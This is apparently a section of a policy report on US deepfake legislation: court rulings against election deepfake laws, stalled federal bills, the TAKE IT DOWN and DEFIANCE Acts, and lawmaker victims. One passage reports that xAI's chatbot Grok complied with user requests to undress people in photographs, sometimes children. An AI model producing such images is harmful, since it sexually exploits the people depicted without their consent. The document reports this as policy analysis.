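Judges have been much less receptive to these laws than legislators. California's AB 2839, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 17, 2024, banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive content in election communications. It applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos of politicians, sued the same day. Within about two weeks, Judge John Mendez blocked all of the law except a part about audio.

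The court decided the case under strict scrutiny. Under this test, a state that restricts speech because of its content must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work. Mendez took the risk from deepfakes seriously, but held in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that California had not used the least restrictive means. In his final ruling, in August 2025, he found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. The law also let anyone who received the content sue for damages, so any offended viewer could sue a satirist. California appealed the following month, according to Ballotpedia.

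A companion law, AB 2655, failed for a different reason. It required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and give Californians a way to report it, and it let candidates and officials sue platforms that didn't comply. X Corp., which owns the social network X, and the video site Rumble challenged it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* describes the free-speech arguments on both sides, including California's claim that the fakes were lies that caused tangible harm. Mendez did not rule on those arguments because he held that Section 230, the US statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what users post, overrode the state law.

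AB 2655 is a rare case of legislators imposing costs on large companies to protect candidates, which the lawmaker-harm hypothesis would predict and Wilson's theory would not. But few states copied it, and most exempted platforms instead. The legal obstacle to AB 2655 was Section 230, which Congress could amend to let states regulate platforms. The First Amendment stopped AB 2839, and only the courts or a constitutional amendment can change what it protects.

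Hawaii's Act 191 was the next law to be struck down. It prohibited people from recklessly distributing materially deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people vote, unless they added a disclaimer. The satirical website the Babylon Bee sued, and on January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park ruled that the law "discriminates based on content and speaker" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert approved of the ruling and called the law overly broad. It punished people for creating a risk, whether or not any voter was fooled. The decision also weakened a common assumption that labelling laws would survive in court. A year earlier, the R Street Institute said that no federal court had blocked one.

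The Montana case began in the spring of 2026, when Accountability in State Government, a committee run by former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, mailed voters doctored photographs of candidates. To mock their voting records, it showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. Another mailer showed a candidate with a petrol pump that priced fuel at "an arm and a leg". Three candidates complained to the commissioner, including Jennifer Carlson, a serving state representative. Bartel sued, and his lawyer told reporters that Montana's legislators were "the biggest crybabies in the nation", according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

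The commissioner, Chris Gallus, dismissed the complaints on August 20, the day before the court hearing. He considered the mailers "humorous or outlandish" enough to qualify as satire (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). Judge Susan Watters let the case go ahead anyway, and on September 16 she found that Bartel was likely to win. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she reasoned that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, but that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and wasn't narrow enough.

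The viewpoint problem in Montana's law came from its definition of a deepfake. An AI image that a committee made to injure a candidate's reputation needed a label, while a flattering one needed a label only if its maker meant to deceive voters. In practice, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), the label applied to negative advertisements. The First Amendment almost never allows a state to restrict critics of politicians but not their admirers, even when both use the same technique.

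Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), argued in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Montana had other options: its existing ban on interfering with voters, laws that require actual harm, teaching voters about digital media, and answering false claims. They also called Montana's law harsher than California's or Hawaii's because it threatened prison and covered people who were only careless. But they overstated one part of the law, telling the court that a candidate could collect up to $10,000 without showing any damage, when the statute ties that money to proven damage.

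Watters's order protects only Bartel and his committee, because a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. CASA*, limits federal judges' power to block a law for people who haven't sued. Montana can still enforce SB 25 against everyone else. Minnesota's ban also remains in effect for now. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court refused in February 2026 to suspend the ban while a lawsuit continues, because the challenger, state representative Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask.

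These cases suggest that laws written to protect candidates' reputations are easier to pass but harder to defend. A narrower law could punish fakes about how to vote, such as those giving a false date or polling place. The R Street Institute thought a Massachusetts bill would have had a meaningful limit if it had covered only fakes of that kind, but the bill also covered false endorsements of candidates.

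### Why Congress has passed nothing

Members of Congress are better known than state legislators and make better targets, so if harm to lawmakers drives regulation, Congress should have acted first. It did start early, and the first Senate bills to mention deepfakes date from 2018. One, from Ben Sasse of Nebraska, would have outlawed malicious deepfakes but soon died. Another called for studies of online exploitation of certain federal departments' employees and their families. In 2019 the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act proposed mandatory watermarks and a right to sue, but it also died.

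Two later bills dealt directly with elections. In September 2023, Amy Klobuchar and a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI-made depictions of federal candidates in political advertising. The AI Transparency in Elections Act, which would require labels, followed in March 2024. The Senate Rules Committee approved both that May, over Republican objections about free speech, but neither got a vote in the full Senate. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in 2025. Senate Democrats tried again in 2026, but by then the effort appeared much less bipartisan.

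Two agencies could have filled part of the gap. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined in September 2024 to write a rule on deepfakes that Public Citizen had petitioned for. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly stops candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent, so it doesn't cover most attack advertisements by outside groups. In May 2025 the commission lost the quorum it needs to make any rule.

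In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed requiring television and radio stations to disclose AI content in political advertisements. The proposal did not cover streaming services or social media, where many deepfakes circulate. The FEC's chairman objected that the FCC was intruding on his agency's jurisdiction, and the FCC did not adopt the rule. In September 2026, Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* told campaigns that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections and that campaigns must work with rules written for other problems.

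Congress has come closer to blocking the state laws than to passing its own. In May 2025 a House committee took up a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate later removed it by 99 votes to 1. The provision was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A year later, Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* criticized the Trump administration and some congressional Republicans for still pursuing the idea. Supporters of preemption wanted to spare AI companies 50 different sets of rules, a goal that had little to do with elections, and they were willing to give up the protection for candidates to achieve it.

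### Politicians as users of AI

Politicians and their allies also make AI advertisements. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reported that spending in the 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies that 2024's total was about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party accounted for around 90% of the 2026 spending. Much of the advertising was harmless, such as AI pictures in place of stock footage, but some ads were deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue.

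By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). That doesn't prove that campaigns broke the law, because some of the videos probably ran in states without a deepfake law or before the pre-election period the law covers, and many laws don't cover AI content that deceives nobody.

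The spending makes it harder to see lawmakers only as victims. A legislator who votes for a labelling rule gains protection from an opponent's fake but accepts a burden on her own campaign. Disclosure laws are an attractive compromise because they let campaigns keep using the tool. Montana's version required even less of candidates who used it to make themselves look better. Incumbents may still gain on balance if challengers have more need to attack, though the spending figures don't separate incumbents from challengers.

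The partisan split may also help explain why Congress is stuck, since a party that pays for most AI advertisements has a practical reason to resist restricting them. It can't be the original reason, because the Senate bills stalled in 2024, when almost nobody was spending money on such advertisements, and Republican legislatures in Texas, Idaho, Utah and elsewhere had passed laws by then. Free-speech objections and the Senate's 60-vote rule were enough to stop the bills. Any new bill will face those obstacles as well as campaigns that now depend on AI advertisements.

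## Sexual deepfakes of private people and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has passed one law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images. Its sponsors did not write it to protect political candidates. A sexual deepfake is an AI-made nude or sexual image of a real person who did not agree to it. Laws use the term "nonconsensual intimate imagery" for both these fakes and real intimate pictures shared without consent.

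Sexual deepfakes appeared before fake campaign videos and for years far outnumbered them. The first ones put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Andrea Powell, a campaigner against sexual exploitation, traced the term "deepfake" to a Reddit user in 2017, in testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Take It Down* (2025). By June 2024, when she testified, the victims included schoolgirls. Senator Ted Cruz listed cases at schools in six states, with victims as young as 12, and said male classmates often made the images.

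The usual figures give the share of deepfake videos that are sexual, which could fall while the number of victims rises, because people now use AI to make videos of every kind. In 2024 the federal bill's sponsors said that up to 95% of deepfake videos online showed nonconsensual intimate images, mostly of women and girls, according to the Texas television station KVUE. Sensity's estimate is similar. Powell cited estimates that the abuse had grown by 3,000% since 2019 and that more than 300 apps could produce it, but she didn't say who had made the estimates. More solid evidence comes from a single case in June 2026, when US authorities seized two web domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

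### How the states adapted older laws

Virginia and California passed the first state laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019, the same year as the first election deepfake laws. Virginia added fakes to its existing crime of spreading nude images to harass someone, and California gave the person depicted a right to sue. Other states followed slowly until 2023. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that 82% of the deepfake laws states had enacted since 2019 dated from 2024 or 2025. Of the 64 passed in the first half of 2025, 42 dealt with sexual material and eight with political communications.

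| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | States with a law on election deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |

Laws on sexual deepfakes had therefore passed the halfway mark of 25 states by January 2025, and laws on election deepfakes passed it between then and July. But the first column combines laws on images of adults with laws on images of children, and some states have only one kind. In July 2025 Ballotpedia counted 33 states with both. Its page for January 2026 gives 18, which is hard to believe because many states would have had to repeal one of their laws within six months. In May 2025 Cruz's committee said in *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* that 30 states had laws explicitly covering sexual deepfakes. By that count, laws on sexual deepfakes had almost no lead over laws on election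 deepfakes.

Most legislatures already had a legal template. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) reports that over the previous 12 years states had adopted various laws against distributing intimate images without consent, often called "revenge porn" laws. Many of these laws depend on whether the victim could reasonably have expected privacy when the picture was taken. That test makes no sense for a fake, because nobody took a picture. Drafters could fix this by adding a phrase, as New York did to cover images that someone has digitally created or altered.

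Lawmakers had an older and better-fitting template for images of children. Congress outlawed computer-generated child pornography in 1996. The Supreme Court found parts of that law too broad in 2002, and a year later Congress passed a narrower version covering computer images "indistinguishable from" a real child. States have had similar wording since the 1990s, so some AI-made child abuse images were illegal long before anyone used the word "deepfake". Laws on images of adults are harder to write because they have to deal with consent, which a child can't give.

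States could use their intimate-image laws as a template, which helps explain why so many could act within six months in 2025. But the same laws already existed in 2018, so the template doesn't explain why states waited.

### The bill's path through Congress

The table lists the events that supposedly prompted Congress to act alongside the bill's progress. The congressional dates come from LegiScan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024), The Lobby News' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024) and the legislative history printed with the statute.

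| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Students make fake nude images of girls at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas |
| January 2024 | Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X |
| June 18, 2024 | Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduce the bill |
| June 26, 2024 | Two of the girls, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, testify in Dallas |
| July 31, 2024 | The Senate Commerce Committee approves the bill |
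| December 3, 2024 | The Senate passes it unanimously, but the House never votes |
| February 13, 2025 | The Senate passes the reintroduced bill unanimously |
| March 3, 2025 | Melania Trump joins a roundtable with victims to urge the House to act |
| April 28, 2025 | The House passes the bill by 409 votes to 2 |
| May 19, 2025 | President Trump signs it |

Berry's case shaped the bill's main remedy, which gave every victim a way to get such images removed. She was 14 when a fellow student used an app to put her face and those of eight other girls onto nude images, which then circulated on Snapchat. Her mother, Anna McAdams, spent months asking the company to remove them. Snapchat did so within an hour of a phone call from Cruz, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bill Targeting Deepfake Porn Unanimously Passes Senate*. Cruz said that a family without a member of Congress to help would "get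 a closed door and stonewalled", as quoted in The Hill's *Bipartisan group of senators targets deepfake revenge porn with new legislation*.

Melania Trump can't have prompted the bill or persuaded the Senate, which had passed it twice before she appeared at the March roundtable. She may have influenced the House, which did not act on the bill in December 2024 but passed it eight weeks after her appearance. The size of the vote suggests that the House already supported the bill and that she mainly helped get it scheduled for a vote. But the House had only a few weeks to act in December, so it might have passed the bill in 2025 without her.

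### Teenagers or celebrities?

The dates fit Swift's case as the cause about as well as they fit the schoolgirls' cases. Her images spread five months before Cruz and Klobuchar introduced their bill. Within days of the images spreading, other senators proposed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. But fame had not been enough to get a law passed for the actresses who were among the first victims in 2017. Congress passed no deepfake law to help them in the next six years.

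The sponsors built their case on the teenagers. Berry, McAdams and Mani's mother stood beside Cruz when he unveiled the bill, according to his office's *e-Newsletter*. At the Dallas hearing, Cruz mentioned celebrities only for contrast, saying that a victim who wasn't famous was probably still struggling to get her images removed. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) also credits stories like Berry's with bringing the parties together. It notes that none of the more than 150 AI bills introduced in the 2023–24 Congress attracted comparable support, and argues that this one succeeded because the harm was visible, upsetting and easy to explain.

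Adult women who weren't famous had waited longest. Hollie Toups, who also testified, had been trying for more than ten years to get real images of herself off the internet. Images of Breeze Liu, a venture capitalist, appeared at more than 800 web addresses. Her former partner had made them, some real and some fake, and police asked her whether she was a prostitute. In 2022 Congress had given victims a right to sue whoever disclosed such images, but lawsuits are expensive and victims often can't tell who posted the images. Congress added prison terms and compulsory removal only after children became the most visible victims. This fits Schneider and Ingram's account, in which children are "dependents" whom officials want to be seen helping.

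When Trump signed the bill, Cruz thanked four campaigners by name: Berry, Mani, Liu and Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina state representative whose son died by suicide after a blackmailer obtained intimate images of him. Cruz introduced the bill "as a father of two teenage daughters". This report doesn't count harm to a legislator's family as harm to lawmakers, but these two men's interest does suggest that legislators sympathize more readily with victims who resemble their own children.

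The comparison with election deepfakes counts against the lawmaker-harm hypothesis on most measures. Laws protecting private people from sexual deepfakes reached half the states sooner, and only they were also enacted federally. Election deepfakes were regulated sooner relative to the harm, because Texas acted years before a serious case, while sexual deepfakes had circulated for more than a year before any state acted. The hypothesis may therefore explain why legislatures acted so early on election deepfakes, but it can't explain why laws on sexual deepfakes then spread faster.

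Wilson's theory fits this case better, because the bill had almost no organised opponents. More than 120 organisations backed it, including police groups, victims' charities and technology companies. Industry support is a little surprising, since the law sets a removal deadline for platforms, but many of them already claimed to forbid such images, and the bill shielded them from liability for removing too much.

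### What the Act prohibits and requires

The Congressional Research Service counts seven offences in the Act. Four concern publication, one for each combination of real or fake image and adult or minor. The other three concern threats to publish. The Act calls a fake a "digital forgery" and covers it only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image of the individual, so an obvious cartoon is not covered.

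When the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without that person's consent. They must also prove that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the defendant intended or caused harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm. When the fake shows a minor, prosecutors need to prove only that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

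The maximum sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three years for one of a minor. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the victim is a minor. A convicted person must also pay restitution and forfeit any proceeds. Someone who makes a fake of an adult and shows it to nobody commits no offence under the Act. It is unclear whether sending the fake to one other person is an offence, because the Act doesn't define "publish" and a court could read it to mean disclosure to the public.

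The other half of the Act applies to websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and to any site that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images. It excludes email and broadband providers. The victim, or someone acting for her, can send a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that she didn't consent to its publication, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

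The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties. Victims can't sue a platform under the Act for ignoring their removal requests.

Two gaps in the drafting could matter in court. The criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal provisions mention only the first, so a platform could argue that it need not remove fakes. The definitions weaken that argument, since U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The Act also does not amend Section 230, so a platform that the FTC sues could claim immunity for what its users posted. Section 230 blocked California's AB 2655, but that was a state law, and the FTC could argue that Congress meant its newer statute to prevail. Federal prosecutors don't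 face this problem, because Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law.

### The free-speech objections

Critics have focused on the removal duty. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that the duty could cover a wider range of material than the criminal provisions and would cause trouble for any service that hosts other people's content. The American Action Forum's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* also called the bill's scope expansive.

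The main worry is that the Act encourages platforms to remove lawful images. A platform can be penalized for leaving up an image it should have removed, but not for removing a lawful one in good faith. A cautious company will usually delete the image, since it has 48 hours to decide and no duty to hear from the person who posted it. Someone could use the process against a news photograph or an adult performer's own work, and the Act sets no penalty for a false request.

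Victims' groups reply that delay harms survivors, and other supporters defend the law as constitutional. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, from NNEDV, a network of domestic violence organisations, describes survivors who lose jobs or housing while they try to get the same picture removed from one platform after another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) argues that the First Amendment already lets Congress restrict obscenity, child sexual abuse material and speech that is part of a crime, and that laws on intimate images are restrictions of the same kind.

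The constitutional reply is strong for the criminal offences. The highest courts of Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont have upheld state laws on intimate images, and most of them applied strict scrutiny, the test that California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws failed. The federal offences share the features that saved those state laws, such as exceptions for matters of public concern. But the reply is much weaker for the removal duty, because critics object that platforms will delete lawful pictures by mistake, and none of the six state laws contained such a duty. Victims' groups have a better answer to that objection, though they argue that the mistakes are worth accepting, not that they won't happen. Letting the person who posted an image appeal its removal would meet much of the objection with little harm to victims, since the image could stay down during the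 appeal.

### Enforcement so far

The Act's criminal offences applied from the day Trump signed it, while platforms had a year to prepare. James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty in April 2026. *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), from Rep. María Elvira Salazar's office, described his conviction as the first under the Act. According to the Justice Department, he had harassed former partners with calls, messages and web postings, and had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He also posted AI-made images of boys from his community in sex acts with their mothers and grandmothers.

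404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge later sentenced Strahler to 15 years. Most of that term probably comes from the other crimes he admitted, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, since the Act's maximum is three years for each publication offence. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) cites the newsletter Court Watch, which counted three successful prosecutions by July. Each defendant had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would do as much about a single fake by a classmate or former boyfriend, which was Berry's situation.

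The first use of the Act against a website concerned famous victims. In June the authorities seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which carried fakes of entertainers, athletes, journalists, royalty, legislators and the first ladies of several countries. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. This doesn't prove that prosecutors favour the famous, because a public site with hundreds of thousands of images is an obvious target and its victims are easy to identify. But private victims are much less likely to have foreign police forces working on their behalf.

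The FTC (2026) began enforcing the Act's rules for platforms on May 19, 2026, and opened a website where victims can report companies that ignore their removal requests. Its chairman had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X. Within days of starting enforcement, the agency also warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation. The letters were not formal findings against anyone.

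The FTC had apparently not sued anyone under the Act by early December. In October it announced an event to explain the law to librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). Six months is a short time to build a case against a large company, and a warning may be enough for some firms. But advocates were already complaining about uneven removal in August, and because only the FTC can enforce the duty, victims have no other recourse if the agency is slow.

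### Grok and the makers of the tools

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so, even when the photograph showed a child. Musk joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of the actor Ben Affleck that it had already edited to add a bikini, according to the technology blog Techdirt. After reports that some of the images might be child sexual abuse material, Musk said that people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences".

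The federal Act was of limited use because X had no duty to remove anything under it until May 2026. It also takes its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law that allows lawsuits over such images. That definition covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini probably falls outside it. Existing law on child abuse images filled part of the gap. Police arrested several people for making such images with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them. People depicted in the images sued xAI, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users.

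Prosecuting users leaves the tool available to everyone else. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology itself, and the European Union has banned AI "undressing" tools. xAI challenged Minnesota's law in July 2026 on First Amendment grounds. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks such apps are harmful and that people should shun their users, but he expects xAI to win because the ban is far too broad.

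The technology industry supported the laws on publishing sexual deepfakes, but an AI company sued within months over Minnesota's law on making them. X had earlier sued to stop California's AB 2655, which protected candidates. Musk's companies have resisted duties on their own products whether the victims were politicians or private people, as Wilson's theory would predict.

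## Sexual deepfakes of lawmakers, in the United States and abroad

Some victims of sexual deepfakes are lawmakers, which makes this harm the most direct test of the lawmaker-harm hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, legislators who find fake pornography of themselves should act quickly. The best-known victim in the US Congress, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, has led a House bill on sexual deepfakes since March 2024. The Senate has passed versions of it twice, but the House has never voted on it.

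### Counting the fakes of members of Congress

In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, published the first count of sexual deepfakes of members of Congress. According to The 19th, a news site that covers gender and politics, the researchers built a search engine and looked for every member on 11 well-known deepfake sites by full name, abbreviation and nickname. They found 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. Younger members were more likely to appear, but party and home state made no difference.

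The number of separate fakes may be much lower than the 35,239 mentions, because one video could produce several mentions if its title, its tags and a search page all include a member's name. The project sensibly withheld the members' names to avoid sending people to look for the images, but this makes the count hard for outsiders to check.

The most quoted figure comes from the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, which put women at 70 times the risk of men. The paper reports that nearly one in six congresswomen appeared on deepfake pornography sites, against one in 386 men, which is a ratio of about 64. The odds (victims divided by non-victims) differ by a factor of a little over 70, so the study may have reported a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. Either way, the figure measures how likely a member is to appear at all, not how many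 images each woman had to deal with. It also depends on a single male victim, and finding a second would have halved it. The gap between the sexes is large, but the data can't support a precise number.

After the project told the affected offices what it had found, most of the images soon disappeared. According to The Hill's *Dozens of lawmakers victims of sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), images of 14 members disappeared in under 48 hours, and those of nine more were entirely or mostly removed, though traces remained on landing and search pages. The researchers couldn't explain the removals but mentioned legal letters, copyright claims and coincidence as possibilities. Coincidence seems unlikely, since it would have to explain the removals for 23 people in the same few days. The researchers also thought that women without a member of Congress's resources would be very unlikely to get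 such a fast response, and the months that Elliston Berry's mother spent writing to Snapchat suggest they were right.

Quick removal may also weaken the incentive to legislate, since a congresswoman whose images vanish in two days has less personal need of a law than a teenager whose images stay up. Nina Jankowicz, the project's chief executive and herself a victim of sexual deepfakes, instead hoped that members would act, telling The 19th that they might be "pushed into action" once they realised that the abuse affected them and their colleagues. In the three weeks or so left in its session, the House voted on neither of the two bills that the Senate had sent it. That was too short a time for a fair test, but there was no sign of the rush that the hypothesis predicts.

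### What the DEFIANCE Act would do

One of those bills, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, became law in 2025. The other, the DEFIANCE Act (Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits), would extend the right, created in 2022, to sue over real intimate images so that it also covers fakes.

U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), as passed by the Senate, would let the person depicted in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly shared it, made it or kept it in order to share it, or asked for it and received it. She would have to show that she did not consent and that the defendant knew this or recklessly ignored it. She could also sue someone who made a deepfake without meaning to share it, if he knew or recklessly ignored that making it was likely to harm her. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover people who make a deepfake without meaning to share it.

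The fake must be one that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a genuine image, but labeling it as fake would not excuse it. Most election deepfake laws do excuse labeled fakes. The difference makes sense because a fake campaign speech does its damage by deceiving voters, whereas a sexual fake humiliates the woman in it even when every viewer knows it is false.

A victim who won could collect $150,000 without proving any loss, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses plus whatever the defendant earned from the fake. The court could also award punitive damages, make the defendant pay her legal fees and order him to delete the images. By comparison, a Montana candidate can win $10,000 in punitive damages over a fake campaign advertisement.

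The bill also deals with the reasons victims give for not suing. A victim could use a pseudonym and ask the court to keep the images in its custody. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovered the fake or turned 18, whichever came later. States could keep or pass laws that protect victims at least as well. These provisions don't help a victim who can't find out who made the fake, or whose abuser is a classmate with no money.

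The bill's supporters disagree on whether it would also reach technology companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, backs it because it targets the people who make and spread the images, not platforms, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks members' positions. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, its lead sponsor in the Senate, told colleagues that victims could use it against X over the images Grok made. The text covers any "person" who knowingly produces a fake. A company could argue that its user produced the image, and the bill does not amend Section 230. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill probably wouldn't cover Grok's bikini pictures anyway.

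### A victim as lead sponsor

Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham proposed the bill in January 2024, in response to the Taylor Swift images. About a month later, Ocasio-Cortez came across a sexual deepfake of herself while scrolling through X. She told Rolling Stone that her first thought was "I need to get this off my screen." She introduced the House version on March 6. Her experience can't have started the bill, because the Senate version already existed, but it gave the House version an unusually committed sponsor.

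The House bill went to the Judiciary Committee with four Democratic and four Republican cosponsors, and ProPublica's *H.R.7569* (2024) shows no further action. In June Durbin asked the Senate to pass its version by unanimous consent, but Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked it, Axios' *Catch me up* (2024) reported. Lummis argued that the bill was too broad and would expose platforms to many lawsuits even when they were trying in good faith to remove deepfakes. The Senate passed it in July, but it died when the session ended without a House vote.

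The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate passed it again on January 13, 2026. The timing had more to do with Grok than with any lawmaker's experience. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) described the vote as a response to the uproar over X. In his speech (Congressional Record, 2026), Durbin commended Ocasio-Cortez as "an innocent victim", but he also talked about Grok and about at least 22 students at an Illinois high school who had been depicted in deepfakes.

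House Republican leaders spoke well of the bill. That month Speaker Mike Johnson told The Independent that he was "certainly in favor of it". The bill then went six months without any action.

### Why the House has not voted

In July 2026 four people working closely on the legislation told Will Steakin of Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a major victory before a possible run for president in 2028. Raw Story's summary of his report, *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), quoted one of the four as saying that everything was aligned for the bill to pass, "except that they don't want her to have this".

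The Republicans involved were more careful on the record. Jim Jordan, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the bill a "very important piece of legislation" and said of its lead Republican sponsor, Laurel Lee of Florida, "We're talking to Laurel about it." He acknowledged that the committee had no action planned and gave no date. Lee said she had "growing concern" about the delay and that such a consideration should not, "on any level", prevent a vote.

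The four sources favour the bill and have an interest in embarrassing the people delaying it, so their account needs some support from elsewhere. Lee's remark supports it a little, because she answered the allegation without denying it, even though this somewhat strained her relations with her own leaders. Wheeler, in *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*, told much the same story for the conservative Daily Wire. He added that a New Hampshire poll had just put Ocasio-Cortez narrowly ahead of the other likely Democratic candidates, with 22%. The bill also had nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties by July, and Semblen found no serving member on record against it in early December.

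Yet the House also ignored the bill in 2024, when 2028 was a long way off. Ocasio-Cortez's own explanation is broader. TheWrap's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* reports a July interview in which she said people had told her staff, under both Democratic and Republican leaders, that bills "can't move" because her name was on them. It is also possible that some Republicans share Lummis's worry about lawsuits but don't want to say so in public, and that leaders feel the TAKE IT DOWN Act has already dealt with the problem.

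If Politico's account is right, the presence of a victim in Congress has slowed this law down, because she is a sponsor whom the majority wants to defeat, not because of her injury. The House could pass Durbin's bill, which is already at its desk, but voters would still give her much of the credit. The case is awkward for Wilson's theory too, since a bill with sympathetic beneficiaries and no organised opposition should pass easily. Even part of the AI industry supports it. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement of DEFIANCE Act* quotes an OpenAI executive who calls it "smart legislation". Kingdon's scheme fits better because it treats politics as a separate requirement, and here the problem and the solution were ready but the political conditions were not.

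Supporters then turned to a more famous advocate, the television personality Paris Hilton. She had already campaigned for the bill in January, and on November 17 she returned to the Capitol with Ocasio-Cortez. A former boyfriend leaked a real sexual video of Hilton when she was 19, and she says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her now exist. She told reporters that "the laws aren't protecting us", according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). By December 2 the House still had not voted. If the session ends in January without a vote, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to start again.

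### Taiwan, Italy and Northern Ireland

Three other places have had a prominent politician among the victims. The table dates each law from the first one that covered sexual deepfakes.

| Place | Politician | Incident | Law | Time taken | Her party when the legislature took up the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Kao Chia-yu | Police made an arrest in October 2021 | Criminal Code amendments, January 2023 | 15 months | Governing |
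| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | Videos posted in 2020 | AI law, September 2025 | About five years | Governing |
| Northern Ireland | Cara Hunter | April 2022 | Government still consulting in July 2025 | More than three years | Opposition |
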